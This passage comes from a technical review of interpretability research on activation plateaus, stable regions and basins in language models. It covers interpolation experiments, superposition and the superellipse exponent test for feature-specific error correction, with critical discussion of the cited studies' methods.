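Because the two prompts share all their earlier tokens, setting α = 1 reproduces the second prompt's run exactly. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve start at 0 and end at 1, so curves from different pairs of prompts are comparable.

If the output changed at a constant rate, the curve d(α)/d(1) would be a straight line with slope 1. A curve that climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 as α goes from 0.45 to 0.55 has an average slope of 0.8/0.1 = 8 over that interval. The remaining 0.2 of the change is spread over the other 0.9 of the path, where the average slope is about 0.2. The flat stretches are stable regions, and the steep stretch between them is an output boundary. With 50 values of α, neighbouring points are 1/49 apart, so the measured slope of a curve that never falls can't exceed 49, however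 abrupt the change is.

Janiak and colleagues avoid an artefact by measuring distance in the last-layer activation, before the softmax. A curve based on probabilities would have plateaus even if nothing in the layers produced them. If "quiet" and "a" were the only candidates, and the gap between their logits fell steadily from 10 to −10 along the path, the probability of "quiet" would stay above 0.9 for the first 39 per cent of the path, then drop to 0.1 within the next 22 per cent. For their dissimilar prompts, Janiak and colleagues also plotted the difference between the logits of the top two predictions, which jumped in much the same way as the distance.

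The activation also becomes shorter partway along a straight path from A to B. If A and B have the same length and stand at right angles, their midpoint is 29 per cent shorter than either. Janiak and colleagues expect most mixtures to keep roughly the usual length because the space has so many dimensions, but this depends on the cosine similarity between A and B. At a cosine of 0.9, the midpoint is only 2.5 per cent shorter. The shortening affects the curve because each block receives a normalised copy of the stream. Between perpendicular activations, the direction turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. That would bend the curve slightly, but not nearly enough to produce a slope of 8.

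### From GPT-2 to larger models

The experiment builds on a research report from two months earlier by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They were motivated by a theoretical argument that a model computing with concepts in superposition has to suppress the slight interference between them, or errors will build up from layer to layer. This error correction should leave a plateau around every real activation, within which small changes hardly affect the output.

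Heimersheim and Mendel ran ten-token snippets of web text through GPT-2 small and rotated the activations in random directions at an early layer, keeping their length fixed. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities moved from the original ones. For real activations, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which displaces the activation by 68 per cent of its length. Random activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau.

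The comparison with random activations is essential because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so it starts out flat around any activation. Heimersheim and Mendel note that the same effect can be measured by distances between late-layer activations. They warn that the effect may show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations unlike those it normally produces. Heimersheim has become less confident in a second finding, about which directions end the plateau soonest, since *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) introduced a better baseline.

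Janiak and colleagues extended the work to two families of open models, OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). They sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books and measured the maximum slope of each pair's curve. The median maximum slope rose with model size in both families.

The patch replaces only the last activation, so when the excerpts are unrelated, the model at the end of the path (α = 1) combines the first excerpt's context with the second excerpt's last activation. After a single layer, that activation probably still reflects its own token more than the words before it, so the large experiment mainly tests the effect of exchanging one last token for another.

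Some of the growth with size may come from depth, since OLMo-1B has 16 layers and OLMo-7B has 32. But depth can't explain a difference between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, because both have 28 layers. The training results are easier to interpret, since they compare a model with earlier versions of itself. Randomly initialised OLMo models had nearly straight curves, and the curves became sharper as training went on, so transformers learn stable regions during training. The sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B.

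A higher median slope could mean that existing boundaries have become steeper or that more pairs now have a boundary between them. To investigate, Janiak and colleagues examined flat slices through the residual stream of OLMo-7B. Three activations A, B and C define a plane, and its points are

X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P)

where P is the point on the line through A and B that is closest to C. They patched in a grid of such points and coloured each one by how close the output was to those for A, B and C, which supplied the red, green and blue. Before training, the colours blended smoothly into one another. Over the course of training they separated into patches of nearly solid colour with increasingly sharp edges. In a few slices an existing patch also appeared to split, so both explanations may be partly right.

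The slices can't show how many regions there are. With only three reference outputs, a fourth region appears as a mixture of the three colours, and two quite different regions can have the same mixture. Two patches that are separate in the plane may also be connected through the other 4,094 dimensions.

Later work has found plateaus in more models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but named Gemma as a notable exception. However, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and similar results in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the activations instead of mixing them, and read the output at the second-to-last layer because the last one is known to behave atypically. Janiak and colleagues read it after the last layer, which might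 explain why Gemma was an exception, but they don't specify which Gemma model they tried.

Later work also found a contrast between real and artificial activations, though a more complicated one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder directions and found no plateaus around them like those around real ones. Finlayson and colleagues moved along circles between pairs of activations in three newer models. They found a stretch of rapid change between real activations, but not between artificial ones with matching averages and variances.

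### Meaning or prediction?

Janiak and colleagues propose that stable regions correspond to distinctions in meaning. They illustrate this in Qwen2-0.5B with six pairs of prompts:

| Shared beginning | Last token | Classed as |
|---|---|---|
| She opened the dusty book and a cloud of | mist / dust | similar |
| In the quiet library, students flipped through pages | of / in | similar |
| The hiker reached the peak and admired the | breathtaking / spectacular | similar |
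| The house at the end of the street was | very / in | dissimilar |
| He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he | was / had | dissimilar |
| And then she picked up the phone to call | her / him | dissimilar |

The similar pairs gave nearly straight curves, while the dissimilar pairs gave two flat stretches with a jump between them. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the two members of a similar pair lie in the same stable region and the two members of a dissimilar pair lie in different ones.

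Differences in the predicted next token could explain the dissimilar pairs just as well. After "realized he was" the model predicts "late", and after "realized he had" it predicts "been". The last pair, "her" and "him", is the hardest to explain by meaning, because the two words differ only in gender here and are closer in meaning than many words that people would call similar. But "call her" can continue with "mom", the model's top prediction, while "call him" is complete, and the model predicts a full stop.

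The straight curves are also weak evidence that similar prompts share a region. Within a stable region the output should hardly change, so d(1) should be small, but the relative curve is divided by d(1), which removes this information. If A and B are close enough together, the curve will look straight whether or not they share a region, since any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. Supporting the claim requires reporting d(1) and the distance from A to B alongside the relative curve.

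The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that this is because more capable models make more precise predictions, even for very similar prompts. This may well be right, but it explains the boundaries in terms of what the model predicts.

They cite a larger analysis in support of the semantic reading. Using book excerpts in Qwen2-0.5B, they selected the pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 and those with one above 10. The low-slope pairs consistently ended in the same token, while the high-slope pairs ended in different ones. One low-slope pair is "003:006 And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the". These fragments share only the final "the", and the experiment patches only the activation at that word. Since A and B belong to the same token and have passed through a single layer, they are probably close together,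 so one would expect a nearly straight curve whatever the fragments mean.

The high-slope half of the result is weaker still, because most unrelated excerpts end in different tokens anyway. The printed examples also suggest that the high-slope pairs differ in something simpler than meaning. In 13 of the 20 pairs, one excerpt ends in a line break and the other in a word or part of one, and a model has to predict very different things after a line break than in the middle of a sentence.

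A better experiment would vary meaning and prediction separately. "The soup was hot" and "The soup was cold" have opposite meanings, but both are likely to continue with "and" or a full stop. "She ate a" and "She ate an" mean the same thing, but the next word has to begin with a consonant sound after "a" and a vowel sound after "an". The second pair should produce the sharper jump if boundaries follow prediction, and the first pair should if they follow meaning. The comparison would need many such pairs, matched for the distance between A and B.

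Even that design would favour distinctions that affect the next token, because it measures the result at the last position, where the last-layer activation serves only to predict that token. It could miss a distinction that matters only later in the text. To catch such a distinction, a researcher could mix the embeddings of "hot" and "cold" in "The soup was too hot", add "so she put it in the" to the prompt and look at the prediction after these words. If the prediction switched suddenly from "fridge" to "microwave" as the mix moved from "hot" to "cold", this would reveal a boundary that a measurement at the adjective had missed.

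### Stable regions and polytopes

Earlier research divided networks into much smaller pieces. Many networks are built from gates whose output is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. As long as no gate crosses its threshold, the network is a linear function of its input. The inputs that put the same gates above their thresholds form a polytope, a region with flat sides. When the input crosses a side, the network switches to another linear function.

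A small example shows how polytopes and stable regions can differ. Write r(x) for a gate that outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and take

f(x) = 10·r(x − 0.45) − 10·r(x − 0.55)

This function is 0 up to 0.45, rises to 1 at 0.55 and stays there. Its three linear pieces form two plateaus and the boundary between them. Adding a thousand more gates with different thresholds and tiny weights would increase the number of pieces to 1,003 but barely change the curve. Counting polytopes treats every gate that switches equally, whereas a stable region depends on the gates' combined effect on the output.

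Janiak and colleagues made the comparison in Qwen2-0.5B, whose feed-forward blocks have 4,864 gates each. They counted the gates in the last layer that had opposite signs at the two ends of a path. Hundreds or thousands had switched, although the paths typically seemed to cross a single stable-region boundary. The count is a lower limit on the number of gate changes, because it leaves out the other layers and any gate that switches and switches back.

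Qwen2 isn't divided into exact linear pieces, because its gates are smooth curves and it also contains attention and normalisation. The change of sign is therefore a stand-in for crossing a threshold. The result still makes it very unlikely that stable regions are the same thing as polytopes. It doesn't give the regions' actual size, and Janiak and colleagues describe their evidence about size as indirect.

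### How the layers produce a jump

Finlayson and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the feed-forward blocks (MLPs). They base this on their own observations and those of Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim, who traced plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large in October 2025. Shinkle and Heimersheim mixed pairs of activations as before, but along an arc, so that the mixtures didn't become unusually short.

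They first recorded the curve after every layer instead of only at the end. The plateaus formed gradually, with each layer making them a little flatter and the boundary a little steeper. The number of layers between the patch and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones. Consistent with this, Janiak and colleagues found that patching Qwen2-1.5B after the seventh layer gave smoother curves than patching after the first, but still a clear jump.

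Small distortions compound quickly. Suppose a layer moves a point at relative position x along the path to

s(x) = 3x² − 2x³

The curve of s is mildly S-shaped, with a slope of 1.5 at the midpoint. A point 0.1 of the way along moves back to 0.028 after one layer and 0.002 after two. Five such layers together have a midpoint slope of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and ten have a slope of about 58. The whole model can therefore have a sharp boundary even if no single layer does.

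To find out whether attention or the MLPs produce the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze each in turn. They replaced the output of every attention block with its average over all the steps of the path, so that it no longer varied. The curve hardly changed. When they froze the MLPs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared completely. So the plateaus in this model require MLP outputs that vary along the path, and variation in the attention outputs adds little.

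The freezing experiment shows that attention's softmax isn't the main cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. This was not obvious beforehand, because the softmax can also produce plateaus. It sets how much each earlier position contributes, and a position's share stays near 0 or 1 over a wide range of scores and changes quickly in between. The detailed results come from selected prompt pairs in this one older model, but Finlayson and colleagues made their own observations in newer ones.

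Normalisation also seems unnecessary. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without it, and got almost identical curves. However, that model was originally trained with normalisation, and one trained without it from the beginning might behave differently.

They then measured how strongly each MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, using the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The Jacobian's size peaked at the boundary and was lower on the plateaus. The gates also switched somewhat more often per unit of distance at the boundary, and this increase occurred at about the same point on the path in nearly every layer. A prompt pair without plateaus showed no such concentration. So gates switch all along the path, as in the polytope count, but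 their thresholds are denser around the boundary.

The relative curve does not show how the MLP produces a plateau. An MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the existing difference between two nearby activations remains in the stream unless the output cancels it. The MLP can flatten a plateau by cancelling part of that difference. It can also leave the difference unchanged and add a much larger one at the boundary, which makes the rest of the path look flat by comparison.

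It is also unclear why models learn plateaus. Error correction is one possibility, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list others. Plateaus could reflect a general robustness that training produces, unrelated to superposition. Alternatively, real activations might lie on a lower-dimensional surface, and later layers might move stray points back onto it.

### Magnification near decision boundaries

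Image classifiers develop a similar pattern. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measure how much a network enlarges a tiny patch of its input space. If J is the Jacobian of a hidden layer with respect to the input, the magnification factor is

√det(JᵀJ)

A layer that stretches one direction threefold and another twofold enlarges areas sixfold. The idea that enlarging the space around a boundary helps classification goes back to Amari and Wu, who proposed it in 1999 as a way to improve support vector machines. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces this enlargement.

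The first experiments used small networks that had to separate two groups of points divided by a wavy line. Before training, the magnification had no clear relation to the line. After training, it peaked along the line. The same happened in a network that classified handwritten digits. On a path that blended an image of a 7 into an image of a 6, magnification was highest near the middle, close to where the predicted digit changed.

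The most realistic test used ResNet-34, a deep image network, on photographs in ten categories. Magnification was highest near the boundaries between categories, especially where several met, and the contrast grew from the first group of layers to the last. The network also magnified the space near boundaries it had put in the wrong place. It showed no such magnification in slices between three correctly classified images from the same category. These slices correspond to the similar prompts in the language experiments, but the comparison is cleaner here because the categories are fixed in advance.

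A language model is also a classifier, with one class for every token in its vocabulary (151,936 in Qwen2). If training a classifier enlarges the space between classes, training a model to predict the next token should enlarge the space between contexts with different likely continuations. This supports the view that stable regions correspond to the model's next-token predictions. The parallel isn't exact, because each photograph in these tests has one correct label, while most sentences can continue in many ways.

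One experiment suggests that expansion doesn't depend on training with labels. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained an image network with Barlow Twins, a method that uses no category labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to the network's last hidden layer. The network had expanded the space near this classifier's boundaries too, so in this case a probe's boundaries coincided with places where the network's own computation changes quickly. A second label-free method, SimCLR, produced no clear pattern, possibly because it normalises the hidden vectors and so makes ordinary distances between them less meaningful.

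An interpolation curve measures the change along one path, while the magnification factor is the product of the stretching in all directions. If a layer stretches the path tenfold, shrinks another direction to a tenth and leaves the rest unchanged, the factor is 1 and doesn't show the boundary. Shinkle and Heimersheim's measure, the overall size of the Jacobian, would show the stretching but not whether it runs along the path.

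The nearest boundary can be close even when a plateau is wide. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that classifiers' boundaries lie close to natural inputs within large subspaces, across several architectures and datasets. A path in an arbitrary direction can still show a plateau because it can miss a boundary that is very near. For example, the photographs in the ResNet tests have 3,072 dimensions. In a space of that size, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest route to a flat boundary, so the boundary is typically about √3,072, or 55, times as far away along the random direction. An interpolation curve likewise gives the distance to a boundary only in the direction of one other activation.

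## Whether boundaries are arranged around concept directions

Comparing many lines through the same activation can show whether the distance to an output boundary depends on whether the line follows a concept direction. The theory of superposition predicts, for example, that the boundary is closer when the activation moves along a direction for poverty than when it moves along a blend of poverty and gender.

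### Interference and thresholds

A feature here is a property that the network represents with a direction, whether or not anyone has named it. Features in superposition can't all be perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), for example, a small network arranged five of them as a pentagon in a plane. An active feature therefore also produces a faint reading along the directions of others, which causes interference. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/64. If 100 features are active at strength 1, the reading for an inactive feature is typically off by about √100/64, or 0.16.

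A network computes in superposition if it calculates more functions of its features than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a network that computes the logical AND of every pair of input features with far fewer neurons than pairs. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) treats managing interference as the essential challenge of computing this way.

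The simplest remedy for interference is a threshold. Suppose a layer responds only to readings of at least 0.8. It filters out an interference reading of 0.16 but responds to an active feature with a reading of 1. If we push an activation by one unit along a feature, that feature's reading rises by 1 and the layer responds. If we push it one unit along an even mixture of two perpendicular features, each reading rises by only 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the layer doesn't respond. The mixed push has to be √2 times as long as the pure one to have an effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this selectivity feature-specific error correction.

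Researchers disagree about whether even tiny trained networks compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes one case, a network of width 50 that has to compute 100 functions. One group argued that the network, when trained with the usual squared error, mostly exploited a mixing term instead of computing in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then found that penalising the fourth power of the error produced a solution that did compute in superposition.

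### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel tested the simpler prediction that a push towards a feature changes the output sooner than a push in a random direction. The prediction held when they used the difference between two real activations as their "feature". But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* points out that their baseline directions involved subtracting the original activation. A step along such a direction removes part of the original as well as adding something random, so its effect is a poor measure of sensitivity to random directions. The study instead used a baseline that doesn't involve the original activation.

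*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* also found GPT-2 more sensitive to pushes towards real activations than to random pushes. However, a real activation contains many features at once, so neither study isolates the effect of a single feature. Plateaus were also missing around artificial activations, even when the study matched statistical and geometric properties of the dictionary directions in real activations. A list of active directions therefore seems to leave out something that later layers respond to.

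*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) introduces MELBO, a method that searches for directions instead of testing given ones. It looks for a vector of fixed size that, when added at an earlier layer, changes a later layer's activations as much as possible. Many of the vectors it finds steer the model in recognisable ways, while random vectors of the same size typically lead the model to rephrase its usual continuation or leave it unchanged.

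### Rotating towards one direction or two

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare pure directions with their mixtures. They rotate an activation a towards a direction d by an angle α:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖

Here d⊥ is the component of d perpendicular to a. The activation keeps its length, and a given angle removes the same share of the original activation for every direction. This avoids the problem with the 2024 baselines.

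The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle α at which the change in a late layer exceeds a threshold T. The main experiments rotate the last activation of each of 30 five-token web snippets at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and take the median change. For each pair of directions, T is half the peak response of the less responsive direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for all directions, but abandoned it because sensitivities differed up to about 70-fold on one measure, so some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost at once.

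To mix two directions, they make them perpendicular to a and to each other and combine them as

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

The combined direction is the first direction at φ = 0 degrees, the second at 90 degrees, and an equal mixture of the two at 45 degrees. They built 33 contrastive directions: 14 for distinctions such as gender, wealth and tense, ten for natural languages, and nine for programming languages. Of the 528 pairs, they kept the 318 with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.1, because making two similar directions perpendicular would distort them.

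### The superellipse exponent

The analysis assumes that the response to a push v has the form

R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|ᵖ)

where the fᵢ are directions of length 1, wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to each, and F turns the total into a response. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions, the angle α for a mixture satisfies

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

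This curve is a superellipse. In coordinates scaled by the two pure angles, it is a circle at p = 2 and bulges towards a square as p grows. For two equally sensitive directions with the plateau-breaking angle α₀, an even mixture gives 2 · (sin α / (√2 sin α₀))ᵖ = 1, and therefore

sin α = √2 · 2^(−1/p) · sin α₀

At p = 2 the factor in front of sin α₀ is 1, so the mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone. The factor is 1.06 at p = 2.4 and approaches √2 as p goes to infinity, where the model becomes the hard threshold of the earlier example.

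At p = 2, no set of directions can be special in the way the theory requires. The sum becomes vᵀAv, with A = Σ wᵢfᵢfᵢᵀ. For two perpendicular directions with weights of 1, any push of length 1 in their plane scores cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, where φ is its angle to the first direction. With weights of 4 and 1, the even mixture scores 2.5, more than the weaker direction scores by itself. Having more features than dimensions doesn't help. If three features with weights of 1 lie 60 degrees apart in a plane, every direction in that plane scores 1.5. A has at most as many independent axes as the stream has dimensions, so it can't make a larger number of features all stand out from all other directions.

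An exponent above 2 removes this limit but doesn't guarantee that features stand out. For example, in the same plane at p = 3, a push along a feature scores 1.25, while a push halfway between two features scores 1.30. The argument also holds only if features are nearly perpendicular, which is possible in a space of thousands of dimensions.

The size of the push also matters. When a push v is very small, the later layers act almost linearly and their output changes by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian. The squared length of that change is vᵀJᵀJv, another quadratic form, so p is 2 for any smooth network whose linear response isn't zero. Only larger pushes can give evidence of thresholds, so it is reassuring that the result held when T was halved and doubled.

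### The measured exponents

The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B. The last column gives how much larger sin α has to be for an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, calculated from the median p.

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
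| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The effect is small. If two contrastive directions each break the plateau at 30 degrees, their even mixture breaks it at about 31.5 degrees, whereas with hard thresholds it would break it at 45. The fitted curves typically miss the measured points by up to 2 per cent, so the exponent of any single pair is weak evidence. The evidence comes from the average over hundreds of pairs and the contrast with the controls.

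The strictest control uses random difference directions. Each is the average of 30 differences between the activations of unrelated texts, so it reflects the uneven spread of real activations but doesn't represent a concept. The interval for this control lies entirely below the interval for contrastive directions but overlaps the one for MELBO directions, so the evidence for MELBO directions is much weaker. The autoencoder result covers only the 33 most active dictionary directions and may not hold for rarer ones.

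The exponent for contrastive directions also exceeded 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It stayed above 2 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layer, the measure of response or the source of the snippets, with means between 2.24 and 2.63. When they tilted 40 pairs of contrastive directions step by step towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

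The exponent doesn't reflect how sensitive each direction is, because the fit scales every direction by its own plateau-breaking angle. In absolute terms, these differences in sensitivity may shift the boundary far more than a 5 per cent bulge does. So the boundary around an activation seems to be only slightly arranged around concept directions.

### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked their method on a toy network from *A tale of three theories*, a 2026 post by Dmitry Vaintrob. The network has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs with 4, 8 or 16 times as many features, two of them active at a time. Each neuron applies tanh³, which is very flat near zero and so suppresses small values.

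Along the true features, p was between 3 and 3.4. In one version with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at a push of 4.1 to 4.3 along single features, 4.7 along an even mixture of two, and 5.9 along random directions. Tilting the directions away from the true features lowered p towards 2, as in the language models. At a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true features, p was already between 2.3 and 2.6.

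Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim infer that 2.3 is probably a lower bound for language models, since contrastive directions only approximate the true features. This is plausible, but an exponent of 2.3 could equally come from a well-measured direction the model favours only slightly. The toy network results don't show which explanation is right, because the network's designer built it to remove noise and gave it a suitable activation function. They do show that the method detects feature-specific error correction where it exists.

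### Other explanations

According to the theory, computing in superposition requires feature-specific error correction, which should raise p above 2. Observing p above 2 supports this account but doesn't establish that the model computes in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge in their post on the paper that they cannot show this directly. General robustness is another explanation for plateaus. If it depends only on the size of a push, p would be 2 for every kind of direction, so it wouldn't account for the contrast in the table.

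A more serious rival explanation is that the model responds to where its usual activations lie. A contrastive direction points towards the average of many real texts on one side of a distinction. An even mixture may point towards a sparser area, and an average of 30 unrelated differences may not point towards any populated area. Later layers might respond more strongly to movement towards populated areas without treating any single direction as a unit of computation. The lower-dimensional surface that might explain plateaus would be one version of this explanation. A useful control would be the difference between the averages of two arbitrary groups of similar texts, which would point towards a populated area without isolating one concept.

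Layers also correct one another in ways that needn't involve individual features. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports that, in five of seven open model families, a layer counteracts part of what the previous layer wrote within a small subspace. If this correction scaled the whole subspace evenly, it would treat mixtures and pure directions alike and leave p at 2. It could then coexist with feature-specific correction but not replace it as an explanation.

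### Whether a privileged direction must be a concept

High sensitivity alone is a poor sign that a direction represents a distinct concept. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts from a MELBO vector and generates hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors with much the same effect. If each were a concept, the model would have over 800 separate concepts of writing code. Much of MELBO's sensitivity may also be linear, which would leave p at 2. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* finds that the directions the Jacobian stretches most produce steering that closely matches MELBO's when measured by logits, which is consistent with MELBO's low exponent.

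The exponent p is a stricter criterion because it compares a direction with its mixtures, but it doesn't identify concepts either. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that p above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

In a later post, *In search of natural features*, Vaintrob scores directions by how much more strongly an MLP amplifies a large component along them than a small one. In GPT-2 small, dictionary directions scored higher than ordinary activations, which agrees with the results above. But when he adjusted activations from over 100,000 tokens to maximize the score, they all converged on four directions, associated with abstract nouns, blank spaces, the word "the" and the continuation of words. Vaintrob suspects that most of these serve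 some low-level function of the layer and aren't features in the usual sense. The work is preliminary, and he warns that principal components may account for much of what he found.

J-lens directions are a difficult case even for the claim that p above 2 is necessary. They come from an Anthropic paper, and each corresponds to a token in the vocabulary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied their test to 100 pairs of J-lens directions for Chinese words at layer 36 of Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. They found no sign that the model privileges these directions, although contrastive directions in the same model passed the test. Because J-lens seems to work well in other respects, the result lowered their confidence in both J-lens and their test. Another possibility is that a direction can be useful for reading or steering a model even if the model's layers don't protect it from interference.

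## Basins, barriers and steering between them

Rotating an activation only until the output changes shows how far a plateau extends. Finlayson and colleagues rotate activations through a full circle, which also shows what lies beyond the plateau, and record where later layers spread neighbouring points apart and where they keep them close. The resulting map shows basins separated by barriers, and in a few cases each basin matches a concept the researchers had chosen beforehand.

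### Basins, stable regions and attractors

A basin is an area that later layers compress relative to its surroundings. Suppose a few layers stretch distances by a factor of 1.5 in one area and by a factor of 6 in the strip around it. Distances grow in both, but points in the area end up closer together relative to their distance from points across the strip, so the area is a basin and the strip is a barrier.

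A basin is a region where the output changes more slowly than it does nearby. This is a looser requirement than for the stable regions of Janiak and colleagues, where the output barely changes, so a wide basin can contain many different outputs. A basin for English, for example, would have to hold activations that lead to thousands of different English words.

An attractor in the strict sense involves applying one map again and again. Take f(x) = x/2 + 1. Starting from 10, it gives 6, then 4, then 3, and it approaches 2 from any other starting point as well. This happens because f halves every distance. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) gives the general condition, which is that for some L below 1,

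d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

for all x and y. A map that satisfies it is called a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem repeated application leads from every starting point to a single point x* with f(x*) = x*. A map with several attractors can't be a contraction on the whole space, but each attractor then has its own basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it.

An ordinary transformer applies each layer once, with different weights every time, and then stops, so there is no definite answer to where an activation would eventually settle. There is one for looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that many of them settle into a cycle in which each layer of the block returns to its own fixed point on every round. *Solve the Loop* (2026) shows that, under an assumption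 about the block's behaviour near the fixed point, the distance to that point shrinks to at most Lᵀ of its original size after T rounds, but notes that a trained block needn't satisfy the assumption. Finlayson and colleagues use "attracting" for a weaker property of their basins, compression over a few layers of an ordinary transformer.

### A circle through an activation

For an activation x and a perpendicular direction u of length 1, the circular path is

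γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x rescaled to length 1. The path starts at x, has lost all of x by 90 degrees and reaches −x at 180 degrees. Running each of its points through a block of one or more layers f gives an output curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). The speed of this curve, ‖η′(θ)‖, measures how much the layers stretch the path at each angle. Before the block, the speed is ‖x‖ everywhere, so any peaks or dips must come from the layers.

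A circle can also pass through two activations if the second is rescaled to the length of the first. Adding another perpendicular direction turns the circle into a sphere. The researchers then measure how much the layers enlarge each small patch of the sphere's surface, similar to what Zavatone-Veth and colleagues did for image classifiers.

The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and the work on refusal uses Llama 3 8B Instruct. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all the text before the token they were studying except the beginning-of-text marker. This leaves little context for attention to use, which isolates the effect of the MLPs. They kept the marker because Llama's activations can have enormous norms without it.

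A model never processes a word from the middle of a document in this way, so removing the text could produce geometry that doesn't occur with ordinary text. Finlayson and colleagues restored the text for one set of measurements, on the length of activations, and got similar results. Barriers might still move when the model can attend to a whole document.

### Real and artificial activations

Finlayson and colleagues compared real activations, taken from random positions in web documents and other texts, with three kinds of artificial activation. The crudest had random directions and realistic lengths. "Shuffled" activations took each coordinate from a different real activation, which preserved the average and variance of every coordinate but destroyed the correlations between coordinates. "Gaussian" activations came from a normal distribution with the same average and covariance matrix as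 the real ones, so they preserved the correlations too.

Real activations grew moderately in length as they passed through the layers, and points farther along the circle grew more. Shuffled and Gaussian activations also lay in an area of low growth, but they became shorter at many layers. This is surprising because a layer can shorten an activation only by adding a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in so many dimensions.

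At the best layer, growth alone separated real from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen. But the AUROC depended heavily on the layer, falling to 0.555 at layer 31 in Llama and to 0.478, no better than guessing, at layer 36 in Qwen.

When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations at one layer, the activations' growth over later layers gradually approached the normal rate for real ones. The researchers interpret this as error correction that moves stray activations towards regions where activations from real text lie. The result is suggestive, but growth is only one measure, and an activation could grow at the normal rate without carrying anything coherent.

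### Barriers between pairs of activations

The output speed is low around a single real activation and peaks about 90 degrees away on either side. Artificial activations have much the same profile when the block is a single layer, so this pattern isn't specific to real text.

Real and artificial activations differ when a circle is drawn through two of them and followed through several layers. Two real activations each have their own basin, with a peak in speed between them, while two artificial ones usually share a basin. Finlayson and colleagues found the lowest speed in each activation's basin and measured the height of the barrier between them, counting a shared basin as zero. They then tested how well barrier height separates 128 new pairs of real activations from artificial pairs.

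| Real pairs against | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pairs | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Shuffled pairs | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

All six AUROCs are high, but the Gaussian comparison is more impressive because it shows that the barriers don't follow from the mean and covariance of the activations alone, and that later layers respond to some finer structure in real activations.

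The barriers could separate next-token predictions rather than concepts, because two random positions in random documents nearly always involve different words and different predictions. Stable regions may also separate predictions in this way. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of one word in slightly different contexts.

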